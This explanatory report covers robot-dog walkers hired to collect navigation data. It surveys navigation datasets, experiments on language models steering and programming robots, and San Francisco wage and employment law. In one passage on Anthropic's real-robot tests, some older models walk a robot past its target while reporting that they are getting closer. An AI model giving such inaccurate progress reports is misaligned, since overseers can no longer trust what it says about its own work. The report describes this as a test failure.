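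Local recordings are more useful when added to a large collection than on their own. A policy trained on 3,600 hours from elsewhere went 64 meters on average before its first failure. When the researchers added 25 hours from each test location, it went 123 meters. Policies trained only on 25 local hours went 39 meters, and one of them could only drive straight. Dimensional could record 25 hours in five shifts, for $500 in wages, and would not have to record the rest itself. *Training Generalist Navigation Policies via Action Self-Distillation* (October 2026) uses a related collection, FrodoBots-2K, which is available online and contains thousands of hours from more than ten cities. The researchers used only a quarter of its scenes because they did not have time to train on all of them.

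The UCLA group behind MIMIC and FlowPilot works with Coco Robotics, a delivery company whose robots people steer remotely. MIMIC learned from only 50 hours of recordings of this steering, split into 3,040 one-minute pieces. The researchers discarded much of the straight driving and kept more of the turns and stops. In real-world tests, MIMIC avoided pedestrians who walked across its path 76% of the time, compared with 29% for the retrained CityWalker. MIMIC failed about a quarter of the time, so it still needs a person beside it.

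The table compares these collections. The last column shows what the same hours would cost at Dimensional's wage, not what the researchers paid.

| Recordings | Hours | Who moved the camera | Source of the actions | Wages at $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnan and colleagues (SCAND) | 8.7 | People walking behind a robot | Joystick commands and the robot's path | $174 |
| Liu and colleagues (CityWalker, robot dog) | 15 | People steering a Unitree Go1 | Position estimate from lidar | $300 |
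| Liu and colleagues (CityWalker, web video) | Over 2,000 | People filming while walking or driving | Movement estimated from the video | Over $40,000 |
| Suomela and colleagues (FrodoBots) | 4,565 | Players steering over the internet | Players' speed commands | $91,300 |
| He and colleagues (MIMIC) | 50 | Operators of delivery robots | The robot's path | $1,000 |
| He and colleagues (FlowPilot) | 300 | Operators of 281 sidewalk robots | The robot's path | $6,000 |
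| Prajapati and colleagues | 10.8 | People pushing a walking frame | Path reconstructed from video and depth | $216 |

### Video and simulation as substitutes

Web video is the cheapest source. People have uploaded thousands of hours of walks through cities, and CityWalker turned more than 2,000 hours of walking and driving video into training pairs. A visual odometry program compares successive frames to estimate how the camera moved, and that movement becomes the action. The estimate drifts over long stretches, so CityWalker used only short windows of five steps back and five steps forward. The program also cannot distinguish a small camera movement past nearby objects from a large one past distant objects. CityWalker therefore divided each step by the average step length in the video, then multiplied the policy's output by the robot's step length when steering a robot.

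Such a policy learns what sidewalks look like and how people tend to move along them, but robot data still improves it considerably. On MIMIC's 400-meter route, the original CityWalker model needed 19 interventions. After retraining on the 50 hours of delivery-robot recordings, it needed 11, or 42% fewer. The test robot resembled the ones in those recordings, which gave the retrained model an advantage, but a company with its own robots would want that advantage. Fifty hours is ten shifts, so even a small startup could afford paid walks at this scale.

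A policy can also be sensitive to small differences between robots. When the FlowPilot group simulated two robots with different dynamics and cameras, including a 20% change in focal length, the success rate fell from 42% to 29% on one and 24% on the other. Data from walks with a Go2 would probably help Dimensional's other robots less than the Go2 itself, and a humanoid's camera would be at a completely different height.

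Researchers can collect training data without a robot and still avoid the stairs and narrow gaps that make pedestrian video misleading. Prajapati and colleagues mounted an iPhone on a rollator, a walking frame with four wheels. The equipment costs about $250 without the phone, and six people used it to record 37.2 kilometers. Because a rollator can't climb a curb, the people pushing it took the ramps. After training on these recordings, a policy steering a powered wheelchair stopped before a curb without a ramp in three of four trials and before stairs in all four. Before this training, the policy stopped in none of the eight trials. Both versions used the curb ramps without trouble.

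The same constraint is a drawback for robot dogs. Spot climbs stairs in 22 of the SCAND trips, and a robot dog that learned from a rollator would take unnecessary detours. Recordings from equipment that people wear have the opposite problem, since people step over things that a robot can't. *EgoWalk* (2025), one such dataset, lists the jolting of the human gait and errors in the position estimate among its limitations. The built-in tracking of the phone on the rollator also made errors, showing movements that no walking person could plausibly have made in 34.9% of the recorded chunks, so the researchers reconstructed the paths from the images and the phone's depth sensor.

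Simulation is most useful for tests that nobody wants to run on a real street. For *SidewalkBench*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) built artificial city blocks, added 11 scans of real streets and filled some of the scenes with pedestrians who react to the robot. They tested nine policies. Those trained specifically on sidewalk recordings did much better than the general ones, and the researchers consider the amount of sidewalk training data the most important factor. However, the policies also differ in design, and three of the four sidewalk policies come from the same research group, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data. Even the best policy failed 0.68 times per 100 meters on long routes, which would be about 61 failures over the 9 kilometers of the example shift.

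The simulator can also produce training data. Liu and colleagues report promising but preliminary results from additional training on simulated encounters with pedestrians. The simulated corrections for FlowPilot came from an A* planner, the same type of program that finds paths in dimOS. In a simulator, such a planner can use the exact position of every object, so it can give the policy thousands of examples of how to recover from bad positions without needing a person on the sidewalk.

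MIMIC generates corrections from ordinary recordings. It estimates the depth of each image, builds a three-dimensional model of the scene, and moves a virtual camera off the recorded path and back in a smooth curve. This produces images of what the robot would have seen if it had strayed, along with a path back. On test scenes made in the same way, the policy's error after one second fell from 0.914 meters to 0.645. Dimensional could apply this method to its walks if the camera images are good enough. That would make a long, uneventful shift more valuable than the earlier calculation suggests, although the method can't produce examples of obstacles the robot never passed, such as a blocked curb.

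Paid walks are hardest to replace when they are used to test robots. A simulator can rank policies, but it can't show that a particular Go2 will overheat on a particular hill, and a video can't be steered. Real-world takeovers also require a robot and someone watching it, though a few minutes of them made a measurable difference for FlowPilot.

The operator's presence changes the recording, however. *Toward Human-Like Social Robot Navigation* (2023) notes that, for SCAND, it is unclear how people react differently to a robot with an operator walking behind it. Pedestrians may give way to the operator, or stop to ask about the robot. A policy trained on Dimensional's walks would learn how people on the sidewalk behave around an escorted robot dog, but Dimensional wants its robots to go out alone.

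## Experiments with AI in control of robot dogs

Pomichter concluded from a comparison of agents and people that agents are "still very bad at controlling hardware" and that humans are "still needed in the loop". Dimensional has published no figures from the comparison, so the size of the gap is unknown. In Maxwell's own, milder wording, agents struggled to control the robots as effectively as people did. That is a weaker claim, because an agent could do worse than a person and still get a robot around the block.

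Experiments by other groups help to judge whether Pomichter's verdict is plausible. The most relevant come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, because it used the Unitree Go2, probably the same robot model that walked around Dogpatch. In its best-known result, reported in June 2026, Claude working alone finished a set of programming tasks for the robot dog in under ten minutes, while teams of people had taken three to six hours. Pomichter was talking about steering a robot rather than writing software for one, so the result contradicts the verdict less than it seems to.

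### Project Fetch

Anthropic's *Project Fetch*, published in November 2025, describes an experiment from that August. Eight of the company's researchers and engineers, none with much robotics experience, spent a day in a warehouse trying to get robot dogs to fetch a beach ball. Anthropic randomly assigned them to two teams of four, one that could use Claude and one that had only the internet.

Both teams first used the manufacturer's controller to make the robot nudge the ball back to a patch of fake grass. Then they had to connect their own computers to the robot's camera and lidar and write a program for driving it without the controller. Finally, they had to write a program that would make the robot find the ball and bring it back with nobody steering.

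The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the team without it completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude needed about half the time. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot. The team without Claude gave up on the easiest method because it believed an incorrect claim it had found online. It still had no connection at lunch, so the organizers gave it a hint. Without the hint the gap would have been larger. The team without Claude wrote its driving program faster, but its operators had to steer by occasional still images, while the other team had live video.

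Neither team's robot fetched the ball by itself. The robot running Claude's code could find the ball, walk up to it and push it around, but could not bring it back.

The experiment involved only two teams on a single day, so it gives little evidence of how large Claude's advantage usually is. Anthropic also points out that its staff use Claude every day, so the people who lost access to it may have been more disoriented than other programmers would be. The experiment tested people with help from an AI, rather than an AI working alone. When Anthropic tried Claude Opus 4.1, its best model at the time, without any people, it got stuck on connecting to the robot.

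Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the job to Claude Opus 4.7 alone in a follow-up also titled *Project Fetch*. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first prompt, approved the model's commands and told it when to go on to the next task. The group ran three trials and left out the stage with the handheld controller because a language model cannot hold one.

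| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that everyone completed | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| Those four and one more | Not completed | 264 minutes | 12 minutes 7 seconds |
| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |
| Fetching the ball without steering | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The five tasks were connecting to the camera, connecting to the lidar, writing the driving program, tracking the robot's path and detecting the ball. Opus 4.7 did each one at least ten times faster than the people did, even though it chose an outdated method for detecting the ball and had to work around it. Some of that speed came from faster typing, but Opus 4.7 also made better choices about what to try, since it finished first with a tenth as much code as the team with Claude.

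On the last task, Claude did no better than the human teams had. It got the robot behind the ball, in position to knock it home, but then knocked the ball in the wrong direction. The human programmers failed in the same way, and the people who did get the ball home were steering the robot by hand, after some practice. An Anthropic researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that worked, and Ilie and colleagues think Claude very likely could too, with more time and better supporting software.

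### Why steering is harder than programming

Nothing in the room changes while a model tries to connect to a lidar. A failed attempt wastes a few seconds and produces an error message, and a successful one is obvious because data starts to arrive. Language models get a lot of practice at this kind of work, since most programming is like it.

Pushing a ball requires closed-loop control, in which the controller repeatedly acts, senses the result and corrects the next action. The ball keeps rolling while the controller decides. If the robot hits it slightly off center, it can't undo the push and has to start the next one from a new place. Ilie and colleagues write that a person at the joystick notices that the ball has gone off course, works out how the error relates to the last command, and adjusts.

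The first experiment also showed the risk of controlling a robot without a feedback loop. The team with Claude told its robot to walk forward at one meter per second for five seconds, overlooking that the other team's table was less than five meters away. The robot kept going until the organizer grabbed it and switched it off. The mistake in arithmetic was human, but a program that checked the lidar while the robot walked would have caught it. The example `move` function in Dimensional's guide also lacks such a check.

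Response time is another obstacle for a language model that steers a robot directly. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a broader Anthropic study from July, gives rough response times for the models tested. With one or two camera images and no extended reasoning, a model usually took 5 to 15 seconds to choose its next action. With a high reasoning setting, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 typically took 15 to 60 seconds. Even without extended reasoning, a robot dog walking at one meter per second would cover 5 to 15 meters before the model chose its next action.

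The robot could instead stop and wait for each decision. If the model makes one decision per meter and takes ten seconds over each, every meter takes 11 seconds and a 100-meter block takes a little over 18 minutes. A person with a joystick would need less than two minutes. Such an agent would do very badly in a comparison of walking times even if all its decisions were right.

These response times come from models accessed over the internet in the first half of 2026, and they are not a fixed limit. *LLM-guided Planar Loco-Manipulation for Quadruped Robots* (October 2026) describes a language model on a local graphics card that responded about once a second while directing a Go2. To get around the remaining delay, the learned programs that move the robot run 50 times a second and the joint control runs 200 times a second. One response a second is fast enough to choose a direction at a corner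 but too slow for a toddler who runs out of a doorway, so something faster has to handle that.

A language model can supply that faster part itself by writing a program that does the sensing and correcting, as Opus 4.7 tried to do with the ball. The model then has the difficult task of predicting, while it writes the code, what will go wrong when the robot runs it.

### Language models at the joystick

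Berman and colleagues also ran the published experiment closest to Dimensional's agent-steered walks. They gave language models a forward-facing camera and let them send velocity commands to a robot dog, much as a walker's joystick does. A ready-made locomotion controller moved the legs.

Most of this work took place in simulation, on eleven tasks that included finding a marked table, getting through a maze, returning home from memory and noticing when the robot drifted off its commanded course. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April only to selected organizations, had the highest average score across the tasks, 54 on a scale of 0 to 100. Opus 4.6 scored about 40. The researchers say the main weakness was keeping track of where the robot was.

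One task tested only planning. The model received a map of a hallway and had to write every command in advance, without a camera. On an L-shaped hallway, Mythos Preview did well after one practice run and the Opus models after several. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 succeeded once, even after 20 practice runs. The models had learned one particular sequence of moves from practice, which would be of little use on a street where obstacles move.

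The group then repeated some of the work on a real Go2. In one test, the robot started about 25 feet from a table marked with a blue X, facing away from it. Many models turned the robot, found the table and stopped more than a meter short of it. Older models sometimes walked the robot past the table while reporting that they were getting closer. Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, detected the table's reflection in a glass door and headed for the door until someone stopped the robot. In another run, Opus 4.6 judged that a small trash can was to the left of the robot's path. The can was straight ahead, and the robot caught a leg in it and dragged it a couple of meters.

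Finally, the researchers tested whether models could steer the robot once around the office hallways using only the camera. Every model failed, whatever help the researchers gave it. Some missed the opening to the next corridor. Others turned the robot too far or not far enough and sent it back the way it had come.

An office loop is about the closest published test to a walk around the block, so this result supports Pomichter quite strongly. The evidence is informal, because the researchers could not do many runs on the real robot and don't say how many they did. But Anthropic has no obvious reason to make its own models look bad, and the failures match those in the simulator, where Anthropic ran 100 trials for each model and condition.

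Both results can be true because "controlling hardware" can mean different things. In a remark about dog walks, it most naturally means steering, and Anthropic found the same thing about steering three months before Dimensional advertised for walkers. If it also includes connecting to a robot and writing code for it, Pomichter's statement was out of date by June 2026.

The explanation is incomplete, though, because nobody outside Dimensional knows whether its agent set the robot's speeds itself, as the models in Anthropic's tests did, or only gave destinations to dimOS's route planner. If it only gave destinations, a poor walk might be weak evidence of the agent's ability.

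Some of the weakness also appears easy to fix. Berman and colleagues tried several aids, including a colored depth overlay and crosshairs on the camera image, but most had little effect. Telling the model which way the robot was facing, in degrees, raised the score in every configuration they tested. A company could add this quickly, provided that the robot's estimate of its heading is reasonably accurate.

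The more important choice is how much to leave to other software. In a separate test with a simulated robot arm, Berman and colleagues paired language models with MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. The language model could accept, change or replace each movement that MolmoAct proposed. On 40 familiar tasks, MolmoAct did better alone than with any of the language models. Mythos Preview interfered more often than it should have and did worse than two older Claude models. On three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do at all, Mythos Preview managed a significant share. This suggests that an agent on a sidewalk should leave ordinary walking to other software and step in when something unusual happens, though it may be hard for the agent to recognize the difference.

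*Structure over Reasoning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from tests in October with a much smaller model, Qwen3-VL-4B, which also directed a real Go2. The model recognized descriptions of a goal but was poor at locating it, and its choices of route were no better than chance. Moving a decision from ordinary software to the model did not help in any of the designs the researchers tried. On the robot, their system beat two alternatives that relied more on the model's reasoning, but by only three successes in 25 attempts, a difference they do not consider significant. Results from a model this small are weak evidence of what the largest models can do.

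### Tests on a wheeled robot and a drone

Language models have had similar trouble with simpler machines, so legs are not the source of these problems. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested models on household errands such as bringing someone butter, finding a delivery near the exit and planning a route in several steps. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI models in practical settings, ran the tests. According to Digitimes, it used a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot on the base of a robot vacuum, and six models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

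Sharrock and colleagues chose such a basic robot so that the movements would be easy and the score would reflect the model's decisions. The best model still completed only 40% of the tasks, while people averaged 95%. Models did worst at planning routes in several steps and at understanding what the people around them expected. Opus 4.7 failed at fine control with the beach ball, but the models in Butter-Bench failed at things that don't require fine control. However, the models it tested all date from 2025 or earlier, and the study is more than a year old.

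Newer models did much better in Drone-Bench, which Andon Labs developed in consultation with Anthropic. Anthropic's *Project Pilot* reports results for 15 models, up to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from mid-2026. The overall task is to fly a small drone through an office, find a particular person and follow them. Andon Labs divided it into five parts that it could run in simulation:

| Part | What the model's program has to do |
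|---|---|
| Reconstruct | Turn videos of the office into a 3D model and a map of obstacles |
| Localize | Find the drone's position on the map from its camera view |
| Navigate | Plan a route between rooms and fly it, correcting for errors |
| Detect | Find the person in the video from a photograph of their face |
| Follow | Keep the person in view and at a steady distance |

The models write programs for these jobs rather than choosing each movement as the drone flies. Andon Labs compared the programs with a baseline its staff wrote with the help of coding agents. In the best of ten simulated runs, Fable 5 reached or passed the baseline on every part except reconstruction, where the best models reached about 47% of the baseline. Averaged over the runs, Fable 5 reached the baseline on three parts.

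On a real drone, Fable 5's program followed a person more closely than the baseline did. Following a moving target is closed-loop control, so the beach ball result does not prove that a language model can't produce it. But the model's map of the office was wrong, and the errors carried over into localization and navigation. The drone flew into a wall where the program had placed a doorway. As in the office loop with the Go2, the model failed because it did not locate the robot correctly.

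A model can therefore control a robot in two ways. It can write a program in advance, which can react quickly, and by the summer of 2026 the best models had become good at writing some of these programs. It can also make each decision during the trip, which is more flexible but slow. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*, from September 2026, also tested this second approach by putting models directly in charge of a drone's movements. Small open models navigated well but often broke the rules for giving commands or failed to end the task properly. Some of the models that steered Anthropic's Go2 had also stopped at the wrong moment.

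### Models released since the summer

Anthropic's robot-dog tests used models from before the summer, and two generations have been released since. By October, when Dimensional's walkers were working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were available. If Pomichter used one of these, his verdict covers a newer model than any in Anthropic's published robot-dog tests. But he may have used GPT-4o, the standard model in Dimensional's guide, which was more than two years old by then.

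*Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026), also from October, compared Astra and Opus 5.5 with GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon on RoboColiseum, a set of simulated robot tasks. The scores appear in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Opus 5.5 came first of the four with 76.28% and Astra second with 75.99%, a difference too small to mean much. The language models followed instructions and understood space far better than policies built specifically for robots. All four did worse than one of those policies, Paimon, at general handling of objects, such as opening doors and pouring.

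The same study tested the system without its closed loop, in which the software tells the model how far each movement missed its target. Without this feedback, the success rate on instruction-following tasks fell from 90% to 80%, the average number of planning decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6, and the average time rose from 32.5 minutes to 58. Even 32.5 minutes per task would take up a fair part of a walker's shift. In a separate test with four layouts of a block puzzle, the full system solved all four. Without a record of its earlier actions, it solved two, and in the other two it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same failed placement.

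Progress since then has been fast. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many robot benchmarks into one index, based on a system's odds of beating π0, a robot policy from 2024. The best system's score rose more than ninefold in the three months to late November, after rising 2.4-fold in the year before. On five benchmarks Playground has tracked since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in those three months. Playground credits the gains to GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which both came out in November, after Pomichter's interview. Language models now hold the top two places, ahead of every system designed only for robots.

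Playground also reports that robots remain slow and that most tasks on real robots are still unsolved. If the recent pace continues, it expects the best system to finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark within a year, in minutes and for about $12 each, which a walker earns in 36 minutes. Playground is projecting a year ahead from only three months of data, and it gains from interest in the subject because it sells evaluations of robot models. Still, the measured rise is large enough that the failures in July are a poor guide to how robots will perform in December.

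Most of the direct evidence on the newest models concerns robot arms and hands. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (November 2026) reports strong results for GPT-6 Astra at handling objects, both in simulation and on real robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) is slightly more relevant to Dimensional because it gives language models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid that dimOS supports. Each model practices every task five times, keeps only its notes and code, and is then tested in ten scenes with different rooms and lighting. Dimensional could similarly let an agent practice on some blocks and score it on others, which would show whether it had learned to walk a robot or had only memorized the practice blocks.

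Models trained specifically for robots are advancing as well. In July, Google DeepMind announced a model that controls a robot's whole body (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). In November, it introduced a successor that it describes as more dexterous and reliable (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*). Both descriptions are the developer's own. For sidewalks, the better evidence is FlowPilot, the policy trained on recordings of human steering, which needed a person in control for only 1.2% of the distance on real routes. A specialized model could therefore already do most of what Dimensional's walkers did. Pomichter's remark was about agents and would be false about AI in general.

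### From a warehouse to a sidewalk

Nobody has published a test in which one of the newest language models steers a robot dog down a public street. Even a perfect score in Project Fetch would not show how well a model would do this. The warehouse floor was flat and open, and the robot had to keep up only with a beach ball. Nobody got hurt when the ball rolled away, and the model had no time limit for planning the next push.

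At an ordinary walking speed of 1.4 meters per second, a pedestrian moves 14 meters during a ten-second decision, so on a crowded sidewalk the camera image the model used is out of date by the time it decides. Stopping while the model decides is safe in a warehouse, but it blocks a narrow sidewalk and is dangerous in a crosswalk. A robot that got lost in an office corridor, with walls on both sides, will also have fewer clues to its location in an open plaza.

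Some of the indoor accidents could also happen outdoors. A street of shop windows has many more reflections than one glass door, and trash cans are more common on a sidewalk than in a hallway. Glare and dirt on the lens may matter less than 华尔街见闻 suggests. It calls poor images a fatal weakness of all four models on RoboColiseum, but the drops in score it lists range from 0.20 to 0.77 points, which is tiny if they are on the same scale as the totals of about 76.

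Anthropic notes that in its drone work the drones flew slowly, Andon Labs used a single office with few people in it, and nobody tried the system outdoors in a crowd. Outdoors, satellite positioning and existing street maps would help with the part that was hardest for Fable 5, though tall buildings interfere with satellite signals and street maps don't show new scaffolding.

In Anthropic's tests with robot dogs, people were also close enough to intervene. Someone grabbed the robot before it hit the table, stopped it before it hit the glass door and freed it from the trash can. Pomichter's statement that humans are still needed in the loop is accurate in this literal sense. A walker a few steps behind the robot can do the same job without knowing anything about AI.

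The walkers' recordings may also help agents test code, a use Pomichter did not mention. Language models do best at robotics when they can write a program, run it and find out immediately whether it worked. An agent rewriting dimOS's mapping code overnight could check its changes by replaying recorded walks. It would still need a robot on the street, and someone to go with it, to find out whether the new version can get past a pedestrian.

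## What wage and labour records say about the job

Dimensional's $20 an hour is 39 cents above the legal minimum in San Francisco. The City of San Francisco's *Minimum Wage Ordinance* has required employers to pay at least $19.61 since 1 July 2026, including to part-time and temporary employees. A single walk is enough to qualify, because the rate applies to any employee who works at least two hours a week in the city, according to *San Francisco Hourly Minimum Wage Increases to $19.61 on July 1*, a guide for employers by the law firm McGuireWoods.

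A few unpaid minutes would use up that margin. A walker who was paid $80 for a four-hour shift and then spent five more minutes carrying an overheated robot to the office would have earned slightly less than the minimum wage for the time worked. There is no sign that Dimensional left such time unpaid, but it would have had to track it carefully.

The margin may also disappear by next summer. San Francisco adjusts its minimum wage every July in line with consumer prices, and the city's *Historical San Francisco Minimum Wage Rates* lists a 43-cent increase in July 2026. Another increase of that size would bring the minimum to $20.04, and a company hiring walkers as employees would have to offer more than Dimensional did.

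San Francisco has required for-profit city contractors to pay at least $22.01 an hour since July, according to the City of San Francisco's *Minimum Compensation Ordinance Historical Rates* (2026). The rule covers only work under a city contract, according to a workplace notice, the City of San Francisco's *Minimum Compensation Ordinance For Public Entities*. Dimensional has no known contract with the city, so it could legally offer $20 an hour, $2.01 less than the contractor minimum.

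Estimates of a living wage in San Francisco are much higher. Vanderflip Financial's *San Francisco Minimum Wage 2026* (2026) quotes $33.66 an hour from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) Living Wage Calculator. This secondhand figure dates from May and is probably for a single adult without children, since MIT's estimates for single parents are higher.

| Hourly rate | Per hour | Four-hour walk | Six-hour walk |
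|---|---|---|---|
| California minimum wage | $16.90 | $67.60 | $101.40 |
| San Francisco minimum wage | $19.61 | $78.44 | $117.66 |
| Dimensional's advertisement | $20.00 | $80.00 | $120.00 |
| Minimum for the city's for-profit contractors | $22.01 | $88.04 | $132.06 |
| Living wage estimate | $33.66 | $134.64 | $201.96 |

The walkers' hourly wage is 59% of the living wage estimate, and the gap in annual pay is wider because the estimate assumes a full-time job. Somebody who did a six-hour walk five days a week all year would earn $31,200 before tax, compared with about $70,000 for a full-time job at the living wage. Nobody has reported that Dimensional offered any one person that many walks.

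Pay for walking robot dogs is hard to compare with pay for walking live ones. 凤凰网 reports that the two hourly rates are about the same, but there is no good official figure to check this against. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics groups dog walkers with other animal caretakers, such as kennel workers, and its main wage survey excludes self-employed people, as many dog walkers are. San Francisco allows a commercial walker with a permit to take up to eight dogs at once, so a professional can charge several owners for the same hour. But dog walkers spend unpaid time traveling between clients, while a robot walk offers four to six paid hours in a row. A busy professional probably earns more than $20 an hour, and a beginner with one dog may well earn less over a whole day.

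### Employee or contractor

All of these minimums apply only to employees. Dimensional has not disclosed how it hired the walkers, but California law presumes that a worker is an employee. A company that wants to treat someone as an independent contractor generally has to pass the "ABC test", which means proving three things:

- A: the worker is free from the company's control and direction, both under the contract and in practice.
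- B: the work is outside the usual course of the company's business.
- C: the worker customarily runs an independent trade or business of the same kind.

Failing any one of them makes the worker an employee.

Based on the reported duties, Dimensional would have trouble with all three. Compton describes "outdoor testing routes", which suggests the company decided where the robots went, and Wang's report in Sing Tao calls the routes designated. Dimensional also supplied the robot and promised paid training. All of this points to control by the company, although an hour of safety instruction would be much weaker evidence than a supervisor giving orders during the walk.

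Part B is arguable, since Dimensional makes software and does not sell walks. In its 2018 Dynamex decision, which adopted the test, the California Supreme Court explained that a plumber who repairs a leak in a shop works outside the shop's usual business, while a seamstress who sews dresses at home from a clothing maker's cloth and patterns works within the clothing maker's. A walker who takes the company's robot out to produce data for its software is more like the seamstress. Pomichter described the walks as an experiment from which Dimensional learned something about AI agents, a subject close to its core business.

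Part C is the hardest for the company to meet. The advertisement required no experience with robots, so Dimensional was not looking for people who already ran a robot-walking business. A professional dog walker might come closest to meeting it, but a court would have to accept that steering a Unitree with a joystick is work "of the same nature" as dog walking.

(California law does mention dog walking. Certain referral agencies, which connect clients with dog walkers, tutors and other service providers, can avoid the ABC test if they meet a list of conditions. This would not help Dimensional, which was the client itself, even if a judge were willing to call the machine a dog.)

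The walkers could be employees even though they are paid after each shift. California employers must pay final wages immediately when they discharge a worker, and in 2006 the state's Supreme Court applied that rule to a hair model whom L'Oréal had hired for one day. An employee hired for one walk could therefore expect to be paid that day.

The walkers were therefore probably employees under the law, whatever Dimensional called them. A firm answer would require the contract and details of the work, such as whether walkers could change the route, set their own hours or send a friend instead. It would also help to know whether Dimensional paid them directly or through a staffing agency, which might also be their employer.

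The difference could be worth a good deal to a walker, even over a few shifts:

| Situation | Employee | Independent contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Two six-hour walks in one day | $280 | $240 |
| Company ends a six-hour shift after one hour because the robot overheated | At least $60 | Depends on the contract |
| Walker steers with an app on their own phone | Company owes a reasonable share of the phone bill | Walker normally pays |
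| Walker hurts their back carrying the robot | Workers' compensation, regardless of fault | Own insurance, or a lawsuit |
| Federal payroll taxes on $100 of pay | $7.65 | About $14.13 |

The first row shows California's overtime rule, which gives employees time and a half after eight hours in a day. No single walk lasts that long, so most walkers would not have earned overtime. The second row shows a rule that guarantees employees pay for half of their scheduled shift, within limits, if the employer sends them home early. This matters because the robots did overheat, and the advertisement promised payment after every "completed" shift, so it is unclear what walkers would earn for an interrupted one. The contractor's tax in the last row applies once net self-employment income reaches $400 in a year, or about four walks.

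Injury cover matters most for this job. Carrying 33 pounds for several blocks is a common way to hurt one's back, and one emergency room visit can cost more than a walker would earn in a month of shifts.

### Other people who are paid to produce robot data

Dimensional paid people to walk robot dogs only to collect data, while other companies get similar data from work that customers pay for. *Would You Hire a Humanoid Robot to Clean Your Home?* (De La Cruz, 2026) describes a San Francisco woman who tried a humanoid housekeeper from Tau Robotics for $30 an hour. She thought it did a solid job, but a person was steering it remotely.

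San Francisco's minimum wage would entitle an employee who steered the robot from a desk in the city to at least $19.61 of the $30, leaving $10.39 for the robot, its transport and all other costs. The minimum wage covers work done in the city, so it probably doesn't apply to someone who steers the robot from elsewhere. Tau may also be charging less than the service costs, as young companies often do to find customers or collect data. Interest in such services continued into the fall, when *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) covered a San Francisco company's bet that humanoids can cope with the clutter of ordinary homes.

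Skilled staff do some of this work. Scholastic Upfront describes a technician who operates Neo, a humanoid robot made by the startup 1X, in the basement of the company's founder, Bernt Børnich, while teaching it to get around. That job will probably last longer than walking a robot around Dogpatch.

People can also produce data for robots without touching one. Slabbekoorn compares the walkers to private chefs who wear recording devices while they cook. The recordings are a by-product of making dinner. The delivery-robot recordings that He and colleagues used to train MIMIC were also a by-product, because the operators were steering the robots for a delivery company. Dimensional, by contrast, had to pay the full cost of its walks.

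FrodoBots players, at the other extreme, steer robots as a game. A company that can make steering fun, or sell it as a service, has little reason to advertise in Bay Area Jobs unless it needs someone on site to pick up an overheated robot.

### The patrol robots in Atlanta

Atlanta offers the best example of how remote operation affects pay. 凤凰网 describes a robot dog that patrols an apartment complex there with help from an operator in the Philippines. It does not name the company, but the description fits Undaunted, a local security company. Hunyar's highly critical blog post, *Flock-Connected RoboDogs*, identifies Undaunted's robots as Unitree Go2s, probably the same model that Dimensional's walkers used. Hunyar also quotes Undaunted's founder, Bryan Dinner, telling the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the company has operators in the United States and the Philippines, but that most properties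 are "really price sensitive and so they choose the Filipino operators".

Dinner described the product to WSB-TV as a "security robot that is controlled by humans", though Hoodline (2026) reports that the robots navigate automatically and return to charging stations between patrols. A monitoring center checks alerts before sending a robot, and an operator can then take over, speak through the machine and notify the police. 凤凰网 describes the robot it covered as essentially a mobile security camera for people watching remotely.

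A property pays $3,000 a month for two robots with round-the-clock access to the monitoring center, according to Urbanize Atlanta. At about 730 hours a month, the pair costs $4.11 an hour. Georgia employers generally have to pay at least the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. Even if Undaunted spent the whole fee on wages and got its robots for free, an American operator earning that minimum would have to cover two properties at once, or five if the operator earned a San Francisco walker's $20 an hour.

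Labour costs much less in the Philippines. Metro Manila's minimum wage rose to 695 pesos a day in July 2025, which was then about $12, or $1.50 an hour. At that wage, Undaunted could give every property its own operator around the clock and keep more than half of the fee. Its operators may work outside Manila, and they may earn well above the minimum, as people in English-speaking remote jobs often do. But even three times that minimum would be less than a quarter of what Dimensional paid for the same basic skill, steering a Unitree.

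Robot dogs are in demand because they cost less than human guards. Damon Henry, the chief executive of Asylon Robotics, said that a guard on duty 24 hours a day costs about $250,000 a year (The Next Web, 2026). That is $28.50 an hour for the work of just over four full-time employees. Undaunted's basic package costs $36,000 a year, or 14% as much. Asylon charges $120,000 to $170,000 for a service that includes remote operators, drones and robot dogs built on Boston Dynamics hardware, which is still well below the cost of the guard. Boston Dynamics' Spot costs $175,000 to $300,000 to buy, and the company estimates that it pays for itself within two years (Fortune, 2026). Henry's estimate and Boston Dynamics' both come from businesses that sell robots, so they probably overstate the savings.

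A cheaper remote patrol doesn't provide the same service as a guard on site. Hunyar describes a video of a woman having a medical emergency. Undaunted's operator, about 8,700 miles away, could talk to her while she waited for help, but a guard on the property might have been able to give first aid. The San Francisco walkers also had the advantage of being there in person. A company can't send that part of the job abroad, so the walkers' wage stayed tied to San Francisco wages.

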